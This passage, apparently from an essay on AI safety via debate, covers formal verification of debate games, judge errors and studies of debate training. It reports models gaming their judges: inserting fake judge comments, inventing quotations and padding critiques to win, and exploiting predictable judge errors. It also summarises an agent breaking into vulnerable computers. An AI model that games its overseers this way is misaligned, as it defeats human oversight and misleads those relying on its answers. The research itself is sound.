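The chain can be much smaller if its states are situations in a game instead of pieces of text. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each situation to a language model, ask it for a move, and add to the chain only the situations that can follow from that move. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

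The experiments used five small open language models on three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, and trading shares. The completed finite models had between 4 and 691 states. Querying the language models took most of the time, and one run reached the five-hour limit. On the lake, four of the five language models had at least a 96% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a conventionally trained program. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four states, too few to get across.

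In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learn the states from recordings instead of defining them in advance. They recorded an AI agent trying to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the computer's responses into categories, and a learning algorithm merged similar situations to form a Markov chain. Two of the chains had 57 and 41 states.

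The chains contained useful information about how to succeed. A smaller language model broke in on 1 of 60 attempts without help and on 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one step at a time. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave model checking of the chains to future work.

#### One opponent is not every opponent

The formula ⟨⟨honest⟩⟩F win holds if the honest debater has a strategy that eventually wins whatever the opponent does. A Markov chain learned from two debaters contains no choices for either of them, so it can only give the probability that one beats the other. That probability may change if either debater gets more training or a different prompt.

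In the game with hidden votes, for example, Bob always wins once he has learned Alice's habit of adding the next engineer, so a Markov chain built from their debates gives him a probability of 1 of winning. If she switches to adding the previous engineer, he always challenges the true approval and loses.

The modeller can avoid this problem by fixing only the honest debater's moves. They ask the honest language model for its move in each situation, as in the frozen lake study, but leave all of the opponent's moves open. A win then holds against every reply in the finite model, though only for that language model with those prompts and that seed.

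Recordings of the opponent are still useful for finding moves to include. The modeller can ignore how often each move occurs and let the opponent choose freely among all the recorded moves, in any combination. The check then covers rare replies as well as common ones, but only those that appear in the recordings. A tactic that an opponent uses in 5% of debates has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 recorded debates.

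## Judges who do not follow the winning rule

The games so far had a fixed rule for who wins each finished debate. In the game about the three engineers, the judge phones one of them, and Alice wins exactly when she reported that engineer's vote correctly. Real judges, whether people or language models, overlook things, hold mistaken beliefs and respond to how an argument sounds, so a formula about who can win has to allow for this.

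### Verdicts with a random error

Suppose the phone line is bad, and the judge mishears the engineer 10% of the time. Each of the 96 endings now leads to a random step, which gives the right verdict with probability 0.9 and the wrong one otherwise. Plain ATL requires a strategy to win in every possible play, and either side can now lose because of the judge's mistake. So ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F win_A and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F win_B are both false in all eight initial states.

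The two requirements therefore need a probability threshold p:

Completeness: true → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≥p} F win_A

Soundness: ¬true → ⟨⟨B⟩⟩^{≥p} F win_B

Working backwards gives Alice's chance of winning when both sides play as well as possible:

- After an accurate report it is 0.9, whichever engineer Bob chooses.
- After a report with an error it is 0.1, because Bob chooses an engineer whose vote she got wrong.
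- At the start it is 0.9 if most engineers approved the bridge, because she can report the true votes. Otherwise it is 0.1, because every report the rules allow her contains an error.

Both formulas hold for thresholds up to 0.9 and fail above that. Alice's best strategy is still to report the true votes, so completeness also holds if she has to win without lying.

If each call gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a judge who phones the same engineer three times and goes with the majority will pick the right side 97.2% of the time. But suppose the mistakes happen because 10% of the numbers in the phone book are wrong, and each wrong number belongs to someone who gives the opposite answer. A judge with a wrong number then reaches the same wrong person all three times, so the figure stays at 90%.

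### Errors that debaters can predict

Predictable errors can do much more damage. Suppose the judge hears the first two engineers perfectly but always takes the third engineer's answer for its opposite, and both debaters know this. Nothing is random here, so plain ATL applies again:

| True votes | Votes the judge would hear | Is Alice's claim true? | Who can force a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 110 | yes | Alice, by reporting 110 |
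| 110 | 111 | yes | Alice, by reporting 111 |
| 101 | 100 | yes | Bob |
| 011 | 010 | yes | Bob |
| 100 | 101 | no | Alice, by reporting 101 |
| 010 | 011 | no | Alice, by reporting 011 |
| 001 | 000 | no | Bob |
| 000 | 001 | no | Bob |

The judge understands two of the three engineers, yet the wrong side can force a win in half of the worlds. Alice can never force a win with a truthful report, because Bob would choose the engineer the judge does not understand. When she can win, she does so by reporting what the judge will hear.

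*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical paper by Voudouris and others which shows more generally that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. So it matters a lot whether real judges' errors are mostly random or mostly systematic.

### Ranking arguments by their attacks

For argument graphs, the winning rule depends only on which argument attacks which. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models judge arguments in a similar way. Their standard was QuAD, a formal method that gives each argument a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. Every argument starts at 0.5. Supporting arguments raise the score and attacking arguments lower it, and strong attackers lower it more than weak ones. An argument with a single attacker has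 its starting score multiplied by one minus the attacker's score. In the original bridge example, where c attacks b and b attacks a, the scores are:

- c: 0.5
- b: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- a: 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375

This ranks c first, then a, then b, so the two arguments in the grounded extension come out on top.

The test used 325 arguments with 303 attacks and supports between them, taken from online debates and the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. Four language models from 2024 read the arguments as a numbered list, without being told the relations, and ranked them by strength. These are the average correlations with the QuAD ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

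| Debates | Plain instructions | Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 19 online debates, about 13 arguments each | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, average of three acts | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The length of an act seems to affect the correlation. With the better instructions, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, but 0.33 and 0.28 for the acts with 39 and 33.

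Newer models may well do better. A low correlation isn't always a fault, because QuAD ignores the content of the arguments, and a judge who knows that c is false should rank it lower. But when the correlation is low, a win under a graph-based rule is weak evidence of how the judge would decide.

### Presentation and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied a kind of judging error that a debater could exploit. They had 369 people each judge one of 68 debates between language models about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In all but four of the debates, one side used one of four styles: anchoring, verbosity, logical fallacies or professional-sounding jargon. The styles appeared equally often on the right side and the wrong side.

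On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their potential to sway a judge, so these styles might typically have less effect.

The effect on accuracy would probably be smaller for a judge who is rarely in doubt. The study measures the effect in log odds, and a shift of the same size on that scale would lower a judge's accuracy from 90% to about 86%. A modeller could add this to the engineers game by letting each debater choose a style before the verdict. If only the dishonest side uses one, soundness holds only up to a threshold of about 0.86. If both sides may use one and the effects cancel, the threshold returns to 0.9. The modeller therefore has to decide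 whether an honest debater may use rhetoric, which is a separate question from whether her statements are true.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first seems to be a large advantage, but some of the difference may come from how guilty the suspects looked, because there were only four stories and each had the same speaking order in all its debates. The two figures average about 52%, barely better than guessing, though the innocent suspects were those that earlier readers had found most suspicious.

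Noticing the style seemed to help. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a style chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These are correlations, so telling judges to look for physical evidence may not have the same effect.

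### Human and model judges

Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after they read a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three short turns each. The human experiments had 507 participants in total, and about half of those in each experiment began with a false general belief about the topic.

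| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Debate helped people and GPT-5.2, and seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4. People didn't improve when they could question a single AI system arguing for one answer, so having an opponent appears to matter.

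The table doesn't show that people are worse judges than language models. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, which also left debate little room to improve their answers. In an earlier paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read, and people judged better than language models under every protocol.

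The study also tested groups of judges. When people's votes counted in proportion to their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No voting method significantly improved the accuracy of panels of model judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Every judge in these voting panels was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, so a majority could share the same false belief. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the case.

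### Weak judges and stronger models

A judge can also fail by not checking what a debater says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models decide whether stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems were correct. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the model that gave the answer defended it alone.

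Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. It raised the average F1 score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings it made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
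- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that didn't benefit, checked the answer itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. The two conditions fit the data, but with only five pairings they are a hypothesis that could easily fail elsewhere.

The critic's first message produced nearly all of the benefit. In the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time. Many winning strategies in argument graphs depend on a late reply, such as answering f with g. If a judge decides after the first objection, that reply may not change the verdict, even though the strategy wins under the formula.

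### What debaters learn from these verdicts

Suppose a checker confirms that an honest strategy wins with probability 0.9. During training, the debater also tries a dishonest strategy that wins 95% of the time against the current opponent and judge. Training will then favour the dishonest strategy, at least until the opponent learns to counter it, even though the checked formula is still true. Training may also never find the honest strategy. The checker shows only that a winning honest strategy exists, so evidence about which strategies debaters learn has to come from experiments that train debaters or measure which strategies work for them.

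Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning high rewards by exploiting errors in how the judge scores answers, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge. Alice solved a maths problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker model that received no training voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The same model learned both roles. For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob.

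Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak for much longer. When an automatic answer checker replaced the judge in training, accuracy reached 77.3%.

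This worked only when Bob's critiques were limited to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and others, accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

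Alice learned to be more honest than Bob did. Even when she was instructed to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak. Bob was instructed by default to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and he ended up making the same kinds of objections as a Bob instructed to argue against Alice. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and errors.

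Bob's behaviour makes sense given the rewards, because if Alice is right, he can win votes only by misleading the judge. The completeness and soundness formulas concern only the debater who is right, so they do not limit what the other debater learns to say.

A separate test rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not Alice was correct. Bob improved only slowly at this, but learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for that instead. So a model that can recognise the truth may still have trouble learning to convince a judge of it. When debaters from different stages of training played each other, the results showed no clear cycles of the kind feared in 2018, in which debaters would swing back and forth between honesty and lying.

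Judges that reason at length can also be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which did not study debate, found that models trained with reasoning judges scored well by learning to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs also fooled strong model judges on widely used benchmarks.

#### Arguing for what one believes

Honesty would be easier to learn if it were more persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is, using four language models and 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. They treated a model's answer as its belief if the model gave the same answer when they reworded the question. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

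All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If this also holds during training, honest arguments will earn more reward from the start. That would support the original hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Some of the paper's other results suggest the opposite. When the models could choose a side and learned that the judge's character conflicted with their beliefs, they often chose the side that suited the judge. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The debaters had also been through training that encourages honesty, and the study didn't train them further. With practice, they might get better at defending what they don't believe.

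### Judging only the final claim

Defenders of debate can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that some protocols narrow a dispute to one small claim, so the judge never has to weigh a whole case. For example, phoning one engineer is much easier than deciding whether a bridge is safe. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues therefore assumes only that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) similarly suggests that debate should still be useful if judges can at least avoid being confidently wrong in ways that a debater could exploit.

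How reliable is reliable enough? In the protocol by Li and colleagues, with ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom when Alice's main claim is false. Suppose the judge is wrong about any bottom-level claim with probability e. An honest Alice now loses with probability e. If her main claim is false, she loses with probability at least:

(1/64)(1 − e) + (63/64)e = e + (1 − 2e)/64

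| Judge's error rate | Honest Alice loses | Alice loses if her claim is false | Debates needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | at least 1.6% | 293 |
| 1% | 1% | at least 2.5% | about 1,500 |
| 10% | 10% | at least 11.3% | about 13,000 |

The last column assumes that we want to be right 99% of the time and that errors are independent. Even a judge who is right about 90% of small claims makes enough errors here to hide almost all of the signal. If the errors are predictable, more debates may not help at all, because Alice writes the sub-claims and can choose ones that the judge gets wrong.

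None of the studies in this section tests the defenders' reply directly. Liu and colleagues asked people to solve whole detective cases, and in their 2026 study Carro and colleagues asked for verdicts on the statements being debated. The debaters in the 2026 study argued for fixed statements, so its results describe average errors rather than the worst ones a debater could find. Elasky and colleagues had judges rule on complete answers. They write that their results give a reason to break hard judgements into smaller claims but don't show that doing so works.

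The experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest, because Bob could point to a particular mistake. But the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. The judge might therefore have to solve the problem itself, which narrowing the dispute is meant to avoid. Kenton and colleagues also tried having Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, without Bob. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. This result doesn't refute the defenders either, because no opponent chose a step and the judge still ruled on the whole answer.

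A direct test would have to let debaters choose the final claims and then measure how often judges get those claims wrong. It would also need to be large. Irving wrote in an online comment that experiments since the original proposal have lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants.
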